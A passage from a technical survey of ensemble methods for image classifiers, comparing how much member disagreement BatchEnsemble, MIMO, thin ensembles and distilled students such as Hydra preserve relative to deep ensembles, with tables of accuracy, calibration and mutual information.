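When the background is always misleading, the two heads always contradict each other, so D-BAT's penalty is almost zero, but DivDis penalises the pair as heavily as two identical heads. When the background is right half the time, DivDis applies no penalty, while D-BAT pushes the heads apart even on cows in meadows, where both are correct. The freely combined digits and vehicles had this 50% ratio, which suits DivDis. An engineer with no labels for the new images does not know their ratio, so cannot tell in advance which loss will lead the heads to different cues.

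## BatchEnsemble and MIMO, which keep several members inside one network

BatchEnsemble and MIMO keep all their members inside one network and add few weights. Their members can differ from the first layer onwards, whereas heads on a shared backbone can differ only in the last step of the computation. BatchEnsemble gives each member its own rescaling of a shared set of weights, and MIMO trains one network to classify several images at once. Measurements of disagreement in BatchEnsemble contradict each other. One study found that its members disagreed about 4% as much as those of a deep ensemble on unfamiliar images, while another found that they disagreed about as much as the deep ensemble's members.

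### How BatchEnsemble builds its members

A layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, let all members share one matrix W and give member i two short lists of numbers, rᵢ with one entry per input and sᵢ with one entry per output. The member's own weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The weight from input j to output k is therefore W(j,k) · rᵢ(j) · sᵢ(k). The matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Training adjusts W and all the lists together.

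For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 entries. Each member adds 512 + 512 = 1,024 numbers, so four members need 266,240 in total, 1.6% more than a single network. Four separate networks would need 1,048,576.

The computer never has to build the matrices Wᵢ. Output k of member i is Σⱼ W(j,k) rᵢ(j) sᵢ(k) xⱼ, and sᵢ(k) can move outside the sum. It is enough to multiply the inputs by rᵢ, apply the shared matrix, and multiply the results by sᵢ. For a batch of inputs,

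Y = φ[((X ∘ R) W) ∘ S]

where φ is the activation function. To run 32 photographs through four members, X contains four copies of the batch, one below the other, which makes 128 rows. Each row of R and S holds the lists of the member that handles that row. One multiplication by W then serves all four members.

This saves memory, but 128 rows still take four times as much arithmetic as 32. The method saves time only if the processor would otherwise have been partly idle. Wen and colleagues report that four members ran three times as fast as four separate networks. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, timed a large image network on one core of a Google AI chip and found no saving. BatchEnsemble took 2.55 milliseconds per image, four separate networks took 2.54, and a single network took 0.63. In Thuy and Benoit's tiny network,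 eight members took only about 50% longer than one. The speed advantage is therefore least certain for large networks.

### Diversity between dropout and independent networks

Wen and colleagues measured diversity on CIFAR-10 as label disagreement divided by the error rate. They used ResNet-32, a 32-layer image network, with four times the usual number of filters. BatchEnsemble was more diverse than dropout but less diverse than independently trained networks, which they attribute to the limited range of changes that a rank-one matrix can make.

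BatchEnsemble was less diverse than independent networks when trained on all the images, but about as diverse when trained on half of them or fewer. Dropout's diversity hardly changed between 100% and 20% of the data. Accuracy followed the same pattern.

| Share of CIFAR-10 training images | Single network | Dropout | BatchEnsemble of four | Four independent networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
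| 50% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| 20% | 82.3% | 84.5% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 10% | 69.4% | 71.3% | 76.8% | 76.8% |

Wen and colleagues attribute this to the members' starting weights. They set the entries of r and s to +1 or −1 at random, so the members start with very different weights even though they share W, whereas dropout samples all start from one set of weights. With few training images, training moves the weights only a short way, so members that start out different stay different.

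All these measurements used ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Wen and colleagues reported accuracy and calibration on corrupted images, and the entropy of the averaged prediction on images from unseen classes, so they did not test whether disagreement grows under distribution shift.

One of the BatchEnsemble experiments does depend on individual members' predictions. In a contextual bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward for that action only. The program picks one ensemble member at random and acts on that member's prediction, so differences between members lead it to try different actions. Over five problems, BatchEnsemble with eight members lost on average 34.0% as much reward as random choice, compared with 34.9% for eight independent networks and 36.7% for dropout. Results on some problems varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs, so the ranking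 is uncertain, but there is no sign that BatchEnsemble's members were too similar to be useful.

### Almost no disagreement on ResNet-18

Zamyatin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2026. Their ResNet-18 results table includes two versions of BatchEnsemble, each with four members. The three columns on the right give mutual information in nats.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, heavily corrupted | AUROC, SVHN | MI, CIFAR-10 | MI, corrupted | MI, SVHN |
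|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.893 | none | none | none |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.884 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.924 | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.888 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| BatchEnsemble, kernel-wise | 93.1% | 52.1% | 0.911 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.043 |

Standard BatchEnsemble had about 5% of the deep ensemble's disagreement on ordinary and corrupted images and 4% on images of house numbers. It was also only slightly better calibrated than a single network. Its calibration error on corrupted images was 0.308, compared with 0.323 for the single network and 0.206 for the deep ensemble.

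A convolutional layer slides small filters, usually 3 × 3 weights, across the image. Standard BatchEnsemble rescales the layer's whole input and output channels, so it doesn't change the pattern inside each filter. The kernel-wise version gives every member a rank-one change inside every filter, which takes six extra numbers per filter. Disagreement rose to between 15% and 27% of the deep ensemble's, but accuracy fell.

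Kernel-wise changes also remove most of the memory saving. For each filter, four members need nine shared weights and 24 member-specific parameters, 33 in total, while four separate networks need 36. BatchEnsemble had over 90% as many parameters as a deep ensemble in these layers but still produced only a small fraction of the deep ensemble's disagreement, so a shortage of parameters is unlikely to be the main cause of its low disagreement.

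The table does not show whether the small disagreements rank images usefully, because the AUROC is not based on them. BatchEnsemble's mutual information rose about fivefold from ordinary images to house numbers, while the deep ensemble's rose about 7.5-fold. BatchEnsemble's value of 0.010 on house numbers also varied considerably over the five repetitions, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.006.

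Zamyatin and colleagues then looked for collapse in a simpler setting, a small fully connected network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The four members of a BatchEnsemble chose nearly the same labels on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. Their weights were also nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Independent networks disagreed substantially and had dissimilar weights.

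The nearly parallel weights in BatchEnsemble are further evidence of collapse. The dissimilar weights of the independent networks are weaker evidence of disagreement, because weights can differ without changing the predictions, as they did in the orthonormal heads.

### Network size, training and starting values

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the conflict with the earlier paper to the deeper networks and much longer training that Wen and colleagues used. They add that much of the earlier paper's gain seems to come from larger networks rather than from the ensemble. They recommend repeating their measurements in the earlier paper's settings, on transformers, and on regression tasks.

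Size is a doubtful explanation. A ResNet-32 of standard design with four times the filters has about 7.4 million weights, fewer than the ResNet-18's 11.2 million. Wen and colleagues also found that BatchEnsemble was more accurate than a single network of the same width, by 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 points on CIFAR-100, though BatchEnsemble trained for 50% more epochs.

Thuy and Benoit's experiment on industrial parts is more evidence against network size as the explanation, because BatchEnsemble worked well there on a network with only about 81,000 weights.

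| | Wen and colleagues | Zamyatin and colleagues | Thuy and Benoit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-32, four times as wide | ResNet-18 | LeNet-5 |
| Images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | Five industrial parts |
| Training images | 45,000–50,000, or a fraction | 45,000–50,000 | 5,100 |
| Training length | 375 epochs | 75 epochs | 300 epochs |
| Starting values of r and s | Random signs | Random, mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | Random signs |
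| Images each member sees per epoch | A quarter | All | All |
| Disagreement | Between dropout and independent networks | Near zero | Close to a deep ensemble |

On the ten unfamiliar parts, BatchEnsemble's members differed from their average about as often as a deep ensemble's members did. BatchEnsemble's total uncertainty was most often about 1.0 bits, compared with 0.95 for the deep ensemble. In both cases, disagreement between members accounted for much of the increase over familiar parts. On familiar parts, BatchEnsemble was 98.65% accurate and the deep ensemble 98.53%. BatchEnsemble took 1.85 times as long to train as a single network, while the deep ensemble of eight took eight times as long.

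Thuy and Benoit also tested whether uncertainty can be used to choose which images to send to a person. They mixed images of familiar and unfamiliar parts, set aside those with the highest total uncertainty, and measured accuracy on the rest. BatchEnsemble was more accurate than the deep ensemble at every threshold, and they conclude that it is a competitive alternative that needs fewer computing resources. Of the three image studies, this one has the most favourable results on disagreement, but it covers only one small network and one set of computer-generated images.

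The starting values are a more promising explanation than size. With random signs, the weights of any two members have an expected cosine of zero. With the starting values that Zamyatin and colleagues used, it is 1 / 1.25² = 0.64, so the members' weights are already similar before training. Those values also reverse the sign of only about 4% of the weights in W, while random signs reverse half. Opposite signs may help keep two members different during training, because to become identical they would have to move a factor through zero, where it switches off the input or output it controls.

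Thuy and Benoit gave random signs a further advantage by updating r and s at only 39% of the learning rate used for W, a setting they found through a hyperparameter search. The initial differences therefore had less chance to disappear.

The amount of training data is another possible explanation. Their 5,100 images are close to the 10% of CIFAR-10 at which Wen and colleagues found BatchEnsemble to be as diverse as independent networks. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could train the same ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 with random signs and change nothing else. If disagreement stayed near zero, the starting values could not be the cause.

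Gillis and Trappenberg offer another explanation, in which the rank-one changes are small compared with the shared weights and the gradients common to all members overwhelm them. The digit experiment fits only part of this explanation. Because r and s multiply the shared weights W, making W larger does not change the cosine between two members. That cosine rose from about 0.64 to nearly 1, so the members' own factors must have converged, at least on the largest weights. Training every member on the same images and labels could cause this, but Zamyatin and colleagues did not track the factors during training.

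### Results on tables and time series

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) disputes how far the negative result extends. It reports that, on tabular data and time series, BatchEnsemble's uncertainty estimates were comparable to those of deep ensembles and the two methods behaved similarly under distribution shift.

How much of the uncertainty came from disagreement, rather than from the members' own uncertainty, varied with the dataset. On a shifted version of California, disagreement rose most in the deep ensemble, but on Phoneme it rose more in BatchEnsemble. On Breast Cancer, BatchEnsemble had the most disagreement on both familiar and shifted data. High disagreement on familiar data rules out collapse on that dataset, but it is not an advantage in itself, as the covariance heads showed.

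The paper hypothesizes that BatchEnsemble has difficulty learning different members in convolutional networks because these networks reuse the same weights across the whole image. Two results count against this as a full explanation. BatchEnsemble members disagreed in LeNet-5, which is convolutional, but collapsed in a small network without convolutions that Zamyatin and colleagues trained on digits.

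### What "measure zero" leaves open

Zamyatin and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little diversity. The members of a deep ensemble can have any combination of weights, while BatchEnsemble allows only some. Dividing one BatchEnsemble member's weights by another's, entry by entry, cancels the shared matrix W and leaves a matrix of rank one, whose rows are multiples of each other. For a 2 × 2 layer, the ratios could be (1, 2) in the first row and (3, 6) in the second, but not (1, 2) and (3, 5).

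Two separately trained matrices would almost never meet this condition. The combinations BatchEnsemble can reach therefore have measure zero among those a deep ensemble can reach, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. The proof is correct, and Zamyatin and colleagues use it to motivate their experiments, but it doesn't show how similar the members' predictions must be.

Sharing any weights restricts the possible combinations of ensemble members to a set of measure zero. This is true even if the members of a deep ensemble share only one weight out of 11 million, which would hardly change their predictions. TreeNets that shared only their first layer were as accurate as a deep ensemble.

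A set of measure zero can also contain members that contradict each other completely. Suppose the first input to a layer is +1 for the shape of a cow and −1 for the shape of a camel, and the second is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The shared weights from each input are 2.3 for the label "cow" and −2.3 for "camel". One member has r = (1, 0) and uses only shape, while another has r = (0, 1) and uses only the background. Both give the correct label 99% probability for a cow on grass or a camel on sand. For a cow on sand, the first gives "cow" 99% and the second gives "camel" 99%.

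BatchEnsemble can therefore represent members that rely on different cues, the most demanding kind of diversity. Wen and colleagues have practical evidence that rank-one changes can substantially alter what a network does. They divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each, trained W on the first task only, and then learned each later task by training a new r and s and a new final layer. Accuracy was comparable to that of progressive neural networks, a method that adds a new network for each task. The new final layers account for part of this result, but in a similar test with 100 tasks from ImageNet, BatchEnsemble consistently did better than a control that adjusted only the network's normalisation settings for each task.

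In those experiments, each member was trained on its own task, which encouraged the members to differ. In an ordinary BatchEnsemble, all members learn the same labels, so nothing in the loss makes them differ. Distillation can instead train each member to match a different network.

### MIMO makes shared features useless

MIMO, short for "multi-input multi-output", gives the members different work during training. Havasi and colleagues change only the first and last layers of an ordinary network. The first layer takes M images at once, and the last has M heads. In each training step, the M images are chosen independently, and head m has to label image m. The loss is

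L = −Σₘ ln pₘ(yₘ | x₁, …, x_M) + regularisation

where yₘ is the correct label of image xₘ. With M = 2, the network might receive a cat and a lorry together. The first head has to answer "cat" and the second "lorry". Features of the lorry don't help the first head, so it learns to ignore them. In a multi-head network, by contrast, the same features help every head.

To make a prediction, MIMO feeds in M copies of the same new image. Each head classifies the image using a different part of the network, and MIMO averages their probabilities. MIMO adds about 13,000 weights to a network with 36.5 million and increases the time per prediction from 0.632 to 0.639 milliseconds.

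Havasi and colleagues trained MIMO on the CIFAR datasets for 250 epochs, repeating every example four times in each batch. They describe the training compute as comparable to that of a deep ensemble.

"Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction" tested whether MIMO's members separate inside the network. It held one of the two input images fixed, changed the other, and measured how much each hidden unit's value varied, then swapped the images' roles. Almost all of the 8,190 values tracked responded to only one image. The result was much the same with three images. Training had therefore divided the network into separate subnetworks, although nothing in its design assigned units to members.

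In a small image network, blending the input and output layers of two subnetworks lowered accuracy, which suggests that the subnetworks had reached separate minima. The heads of an ordinary multi-head network reached the same minimum.

### Whether MIMO matches independent networks

Havasi and colleagues compared the average disagreement between pairs of members on CIFAR-10 test images, using both how often their labels differed and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table shows these results alongside the calibration error on corrupted images, which was 0.153 for a single network.

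| Method (members) | Disagreement between members, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, corrupted images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head (3) | Almost none | 0.144 | 0.64 ms |
| TreeNet (3) | More, but predictions still correlated | 0.137 | 0.96 ms |
| BatchEnsemble (4) | More, but predictions still correlated | 0.129 | 2.55 ms |
| MIMO (3) | As much as independent networks | 0.112 | 0.64 ms |
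| Deep ensemble (4) | Reference | 0.087 | 2.54 ms |

The TreeNet shared two of its three main groups of layers. BatchEnsemble's members differed from one another in this comparison, which supports Wen and colleagues rather than Zamyatin and colleagues.

Havasi and colleagues' measurements do not fully support their conclusion that MIMO "faithfully replicates the behaviour of a Deep Ensemble" within one network. They measured disagreement on images like those in the training set, which is the least demanding test, and did not divide it by the error rate. Each subnetwork is somewhat less accurate than a full network, so part of the disagreement between subnetworks may come from additional mistakes.

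MIMO also falls short of a deep ensemble on corrupted images. It raised accuracy from 76.1% for a single network to 76.6%, while the deep ensemble reached 77.9%. The gap could come from the deep ensemble having four members to MIMO's three, or from MIMO's subnetworks being weaker or disagreeing less on these images.

Thuy and Benoit did measure disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. MIMO's three members chose different labels on the unfamiliar parts almost as often as the deep ensemble's members did, but with less confidence. Mutual information rose only slightly from familiar to unfamiliar parts, and most of the increase in total uncertainty came from each member being unsure. For example, two members that give two labels probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) choose different labels, but neither is confident.

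MIMO was also less accurate than a single network on familiar parts (96.63% versus 97.72%), possibly because LeNet-5 is too small to hold three good subnetworks.

### The need for spare capacity

MIMO depends on a network having more weights than one member needs. Havasi and colleagues start from earlier findings that removing 70% to 80% of a network's connections need not reduce its accuracy, which suggests room for three or four members. On CIFAR, MIMO performed best with two to four members. With more members, each had less of the network to use and became less accurate. Stronger regularisation, which limits how much capacity a network can use, hurt MIMO more than an ordinary network, and the effect grew with the number of members.

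ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, did not have enough capacity even for two independent members. Havasi and colleagues solved this by giving both heads the same image for a fraction ρ of the training examples. The heads can use the same features on those examples, which makes each member more accurate but also makes the members more alike. As ρ approaches 1, the method becomes an ordinary multi-head network and the benefit of averaging disappears.

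They chose ρ = 0.6 for ImageNet. MIMO then reached 77.5% accuracy, the same as a deep ensemble of four and above the single network's 76.1%. On corrupted images it was more accurate than the deep ensemble, at 43.3% against 42.1%. But its calibration error on those images was 0.106, no better than the single network's 0.105, while the deep ensemble's was 0.051. They did not report disagreement between the two members for this experiment, but both members received the same image 60% of the time in training, so training did much less to make them differ.

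*MixMo* (2021), which generalises MIMO, also identifies the main problem as homogenisation, the tendency of subnetworks to become alike. A larger network helps MIMO because it can hold several members that don't share features. The largest models are therefore the natural candidates for MIMO, provided that their training task leaves capacity unused.

### Separate small networks in one pass

If the members need their own parts of the network, an engineer can assign those parts in advance. Havasi and colleagues included a simple version of this as a comparison, a deep ensemble of four networks, each with half the usual number of filters. Halving the filters cuts a layer's weights to about a quarter, so the four networks together are about as large as one normal network.

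This thin ensemble was 96.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.4% for MIMO and 96.6% for the full deep ensemble. On corrupted images its calibration error was 0.089, almost equal to the deep ensemble's 0.087 and better than MIMO's 0.112. A prediction took 0.82 milliseconds, about 30% longer than with a single network.

Ensembles of small independent networks are not always more accurate than BatchEnsemble at equal total size. Wen and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with four independent networks of 14 layers instead of 32, and BatchEnsemble was more accurate on CIFAR-100, at 80.3% against 79.1%. They made the networks shallower but kept their width, so this result may differ from the earlier one because the two experiments reduced the number of weights in different ways.

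Packed-Ensembles, published by Laurent, Lafage and colleagues in 2022, runs several thin networks side by side inside a single network. It uses grouped convolutions, which divide a layer's channels into groups and connect each group only to its counterpart in the next layer. Splitting a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs into four groups gives each group 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights, for a total of 65,536. Doubling the width of every group brings the total to 262,144, the same as in the original layer.

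The members of a thin ensemble have separate weights and random starts, so they are a deep ensemble of smaller networks. They don't share weights as BatchEnsemble's members do, or have to find their own parts of one network as MIMO's do. Their disagreement can still differ from that of full-sized networks, because a thin network may be unable to learn some of the cues that a wide one can. Havasi and colleagues did not include the thin ensemble in their comparison of disagreement, so its good calibration is only indirect evidence that its members disagree where full-sized networks would.

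## Distilling a deep ensemble's average or its members

Distillation starts with a trained deep ensemble. A new network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of the ensemble's networks, its teachers, and then replaces them. This saves computation only at prediction time. In *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022) distilled four teachers into one student. The teachers took 6.2 hours to train and the student took another 1.6, but the student then took 0.107 milliseconds to process each image, compared with 0.390 for the teachers.

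A student can learn the teachers' average prediction, or it can have several members that each learn from a different teacher. Only the second arrangement can preserve the teachers' disagreement, and on ordinary photographs, two designs of this kind kept about a tenth of it or less.

### The loss averages the teachers

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

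p(c; τ) = exp(z_c / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, and raw scores of 6, 2 and 0 then give probabilities of 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At τ = 4, the same scores give 63%, 23% and 14%. The higher temperature enlarges the small probabilities, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks the wrong labels.

In the standard method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed in 2015, the student minimises

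loss = (1 − α) · H(y, s) + α τ² · H(q_τ, s_τ), where H(a, b) = −Σ a(c) ln b(c)

Here y is the correct label, s is the student's prediction, and q_τ and s_τ are the teachers' average prediction and the student's prediction at temperature τ. The weight α sets the balance between learning from the labels and from the teachers. The factor τ² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures.

Showing the student each teacher's prediction separately would make no difference, as long as the student gives only one prediction per image. At τ = 1, the student's average divergence from the M teachers splits into two parts:

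(1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ s) = KL(q ‖ s) + MI

The student can reduce the first part to zero by copying the average q. The second part, the teachers' mutual information on that image, does not depend on the student.

A perfect student therefore predicts (0.5, 0.5) both when two teachers each predict (0.5, 0.5) and when one predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). In the second case the training loss cannot fall below 0.64 nats, but no calculation on the finished student's output can distinguish the two cases. This loss of information motivated *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), which also trains the student to predict the spread of the teachers' predictions.

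### What a student of the average keeps

Nam, Lee and colleagues compared students trained on a deep ensemble's average prediction with ordinary networks of the same design and with the ensembles themselves. The table gives accuracy on familiar images.

| Images and number of teachers | Single network | Student of the average | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four | 93.1% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
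| CIFAR-100, four | 77.9% | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet (ResNet-18), four | 64.8% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet, two | 76.8% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

The student was always more accurate than the single network, but the share of the ensemble's gain it kept ranged from about a fifth on ImageNet to nine-tenths on Tiny ImageNet. Part of the improvement comes from distillation itself. On Tiny ImageNet, distilling one ResNet-18 into another raised accuracy from 64.8% to 67.3%, more than half of the improvement from four teachers.

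Distilled students are often still well calibrated on familiar images, though sometimes only after temperature scaling. The ImageNet student had a calibration error of 0.028, compared with 0.040 for a single network and 0.018 for the ensemble, and scaling lowered the student's error to 0.017. On CIFAR-100, the student's error was 0.130 before scaling, worse than a single network's 0.060, and 0.046 after.

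The student fell further behind under distribution shift. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its accuracy was 48.8% and the ensemble's was 51.1%, but its calibration error was 0.341, three times the ensemble's 0.114. The student had learned to imitate the teachers on uncorrupted training images, which does not guarantee that it will become less confident on the corrupted images where they do.

### One part of the student for each teacher

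One-to-one distillation gives the student M members and assigns a teacher to each:

loss = Σₘ [(1 − α) · H(y, sₘ) + α τ² · H(tₘ, sₘ)]

where tₘ and sₘ are the predictions of teacher m and student member m, and the second term uses their softened versions. Unlike heads that all learn the same labels, these members reduce their loss by differing wherever their teachers do.

The distilled members can share most of their weights. In *Hydra*, Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020) gave the student a shared body with a separate head for each teacher. Mariet, Jenatton and colleagues instead used a BatchEnsemble as the student, with separate rank-one factors for each teacher applied to shared weights.

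On CIFAR-10, Hydra was distilled from an ensemble of 50 ResNet-20 networks. Its body was a ResNet-20 without the last block of layers, and each head had its own version of that block. Hydra needed 13% of the ensemble's arithmetic and 29% of its weights, which is still nearly seven times the arithmetic and 14 times the weights of a single ResNet-20, so its heads were much larger than the linear heads discussed earlier.

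| Ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 92.3% | 0.239 | 0.1055 |
| Student of the average | 89.3% | 0.360 | none |
| Hydra | 89.9% | 0.318 | 0.0074 |

Hydra was slightly more accurate than the student trained on the ensemble's average and had a better likelihood, but its heads had only 7% of the teachers' mutual information. Tran and colleagues conclude that Hydra preserves the diversity of the ensemble's predictions, although they acknowledge that its mutual information is well below the ensemble's on these images.

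For other test sets, they report the average absolute difference per image between Hydra's mutual information and the ensemble's. A student with identical heads has zero mutual information, so its score would be the ensemble's average mutual information, which is 0.1055 on the ordinary test images. Hydra scored 0.098, which is only slightly better.

On images of house numbers, the difference was 0.361. We cannot convert this to a share of the disagreement without the ensemble's average on those images, but it is too large for a close match. Hydra's heads probably disagreed too little, as they did on ordinary images.

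The results on handwritten digits are also hard to interpret. The teachers had a mutual information of about 0.00001 on the ordinary test digits, so Hydra could match them just by having heads that agree. The differences were larger on images unlike the training data, at 0.053 for rotated digits and 0.272 for pictures of clothing.

Hydra did better on a toy problem with ten small networks and points arranged in spirals. As in the ensemble, its mutual information was low where the classes overlapped and high outside the data, though on a slightly smaller scale. So the heads can reproduce a pattern of disagreement when the problem is simple enough.

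Hydra's training may partly explain its difficulty with photographs. Tran and colleagues first train it with one head, which learns the teachers' average. They then give each teacher a copy of this head and train each copy on its own teacher's predictions. All 50 heads therefore start out identical and diverge only because their teachers differ. They chose this procedure because training sometimes failed to converge without it. Larger heads, with three blocks of layers instead of one, brought the mutual information closer to the ensemble's on shifted images.

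### Teachers that agree on their training data

*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) identified a problem that affects every student design. Distillation normally reuses the teachers' training images. Large networks fit those images almost perfectly, so all the teachers give the correct label with high confidence, and their predictions are nearly the same.

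Nam, Yoon and colleagues measured the disagreement between four ResNet-32 teachers on CIFAR-10. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of teachers was 0.225 on test images but only 0.022 on training images. A student could therefore match every teacher perfectly on the training images and still be trained on only about a tenth of the disagreement that the teachers show on new ones. A higher temperature enlarges the remaining differences, but this experiment already used τ = 4, and the students' members were still very similar.

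One-to-one distillation even reduced the disagreement among the ensemble's members, although it improved accuracy. A four-member BatchEnsemble that learned from the labels alone had an average pairwise divergence of 0.014 on test images and an accuracy of 93.4%. One that also learned from the four teachers had a divergence of 0.008 and an accuracy of 94.0%.

The student's design is another obstacle. Even without distillation, the BatchEnsemble had only 6% of the teachers' divergence. Zamyatin and colleagues found a similar near-collapse with a different network, although *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* reports much better results on tabular and time-series data. This network was a ResNet-32 trained for 250 epochs, so a shallow network or a short training run probably doesn't fully explain the low disagreement.

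Giving each member its own teacher also had little effect on the final prediction when the training images were unchanged. On CIFAR-100, Nam, Lee and colleagues found that a BatchEnsemble student with four separate teachers reached 78.9% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 1.035. A student that makes a single set of predictions, trained on the ensemble's average, reached 79.1% and 1.038.

### Changing the images until the teachers differ

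Nam, Yoon and colleagues kept the one-to-one loss but changed the images using output diversified sampling. This is a technique from research on adversarial attacks for finding small changes to an input that have a large effect on a network's output.

For each training image x, the procedure picks one teacher r at random and draws a list w of random numbers between −1 and 1, one for each label. It then computes

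ε = ∇ₓ[w · t_r(x)] / ‖∇ₓ[w · t_r(x)]‖ and x̃ = x + η ε

where t_r(x) is the teacher's softened prediction. The gradient ∇ₓ gives the change to the pixels that increases w · t_r(x) fastest. Dividing by its length leaves only the direction, and η sets the size of the step. If w is 0.9 for "cow" and −0.7 for "camel", the changed photograph x̃ moves the teacher's prediction towards "cow" and away from "camel". The next draw of w may do the opposite.

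Every teacher then makes a prediction on x̃, and each student member learns to match its own teacher's prediction. The part of the loss that uses the correct label is still computed on the original photograph.

Computing a separate image change for every teacher would take too long, so Nam, Yoon and colleagues rely on a change computed from one teacher to separate the other teachers' predictions as well. They assume that the teachers' Jacobians are related. A Jacobian is the table of derivatives showing how each output responds to each pixel. If teacher 1's Jacobian is roughly a matrix R times teacher 2's, a change that pushes teacher 1's prediction in the direction w acts on teacher 2 as if the direction were Rᵀw, so the two predictions move differently.

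The measurements support this assumption. On the CIFAR-10 training images, the change raised the average divergence between teachers from 0.022 to 0.476, about twice the value on unchanged test images. Random noise raised it only to 0.025.

The teachers' predictions still have to be informative. In another test, Nam, Yoon and colleagues distilled on images with adversarial changes, which push a teacher towards the wrong label. The student's accuracy fell from 94.0% with unchanged images to 93.3%.

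### Learning how the teachers respond to change

The method can also be read as a way of matching the teachers' Jacobians. For small random changes ε, the expected distillation loss is approximately

E[L(x + ε)] ≈ L(x) − E[Σₖ (ε · ∇tₖ)(ε · ∇sₖ) / sₖ]

where tₖ and sₖ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for label k. The term ε · ∇tₖ is the amount by which the change ε raises or lowers the teacher's probability. The product of the two responses lowers the loss when they have the same sign, so the student learns to respond to changes as the teacher does.

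Two teachers can both give "cow" a probability of 99% for a photograph of a cow on grass, even if one relies on the animal's shape and the other on the grass. A student can't tell the teachers apart from these predictions alone. But changing the grass slightly affects only the second teacher's prediction, so students that learn how each teacher responds to such changes could in principle learn the different cues too.

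Random noise could also work but would need many more samples. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and most random changes to them don't affect the features that distinguish one class from another. Nam, Yoon and colleagues use the teacher's gradient because it points to changes that affect the prediction.

### Scores that match without the disagreement

The largest improvement came on CIFAR-100, with WideResNet-28-10 teachers and a BatchEnsemble student of the same design. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* reports each student's deep-ensemble equivalent, which is the number of independent networks whose averaged prediction would have the same likelihood as the student's, interpolated between whole numbers.

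| Four members, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Deep-ensemble equivalent | Entropy, CIFAR-100 | Entropy, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble from scratch | 80.3% | 1.45 | 0.330 | 0.989 |
| Plain one-to-one distillation | 80.5% | 1.58 | 0.425 | 1.226 |
| Distillation with changed images | 81.9% | 3.30 | 0.816 | 2.072 |
| Teachers | 82.5% | 4 | 0.894 | 2.093 |

With changed images, the student matched the likelihood of 3.3 independent networks, although it had only a quarter of the teachers' weights. The table gives the equivalents after temperature scaling; without it they are 0.97, 1.00 and 3.99, so the changed images also corrected much of the student's overconfidence. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the calibration error fell from 0.216 with plain distillation to 0.104, close to the teachers' 0.096.

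The same treatment helped less on CIFAR-10. On corrupted images, the calibration error fell only from 0.196 to 0.178, and accuracy dropped from 72.7% to 70.5%. The teachers' calibration error was 0.093.

Likelihood and entropy depend only on the averaged prediction, so none of these scores shows that the student copied the teachers' disagreement. The student's entropy on house numbers almost equals the teachers', but the student also became less confident on familiar images. With plain distillation, its entropy was 2.9 times as high on house numbers as on CIFAR-100 images. With changed images, the ratio was 2.5.

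The direct evidence is a set of plots by Nam, Yoon and colleagues. The plots group CIFAR-10 images by the confidence of the least confident member and show the divergence between members in each group. The table gives the average over all test images.

| Four ResNet-32 members, CIFAR-10 test images | Average pairwise divergence | Share of the teachers' value |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.225 | 100% |
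| BatchEnsemble from scratch | 0.014 | 6% |
| Plain one-to-one distillation | 0.008 | 4% |
| Distillation with random noise | 0.011 | 5% |
| Distillation with changed images | 0.024 | 11% |

Changing the images gave the student three times as much disagreement as plain distillation did, but still only about a ninth of the teachers' disagreement. On the same dataset, its unscaled deep-ensemble equivalent was 1.94, meaning that it had the likelihood of almost two independent networks, though with far less disagreement than such networks have.

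These averages also do not show whether the student's members disagree on the same images as the teachers. An experimenter could check this by taking images where two teachers confidently contradict each other and counting how often each student member gives its own teacher's answer. If the members have learned only the average, they will all give much the same answer or all be unsure.

### Members averaged into one network

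Nam, Lee and colleagues improved the search for useful images and then dispensed with the members altogether. Their changes to the images follow

ε ∝ ∇ₓ[D_T(x) − D_S(x)]

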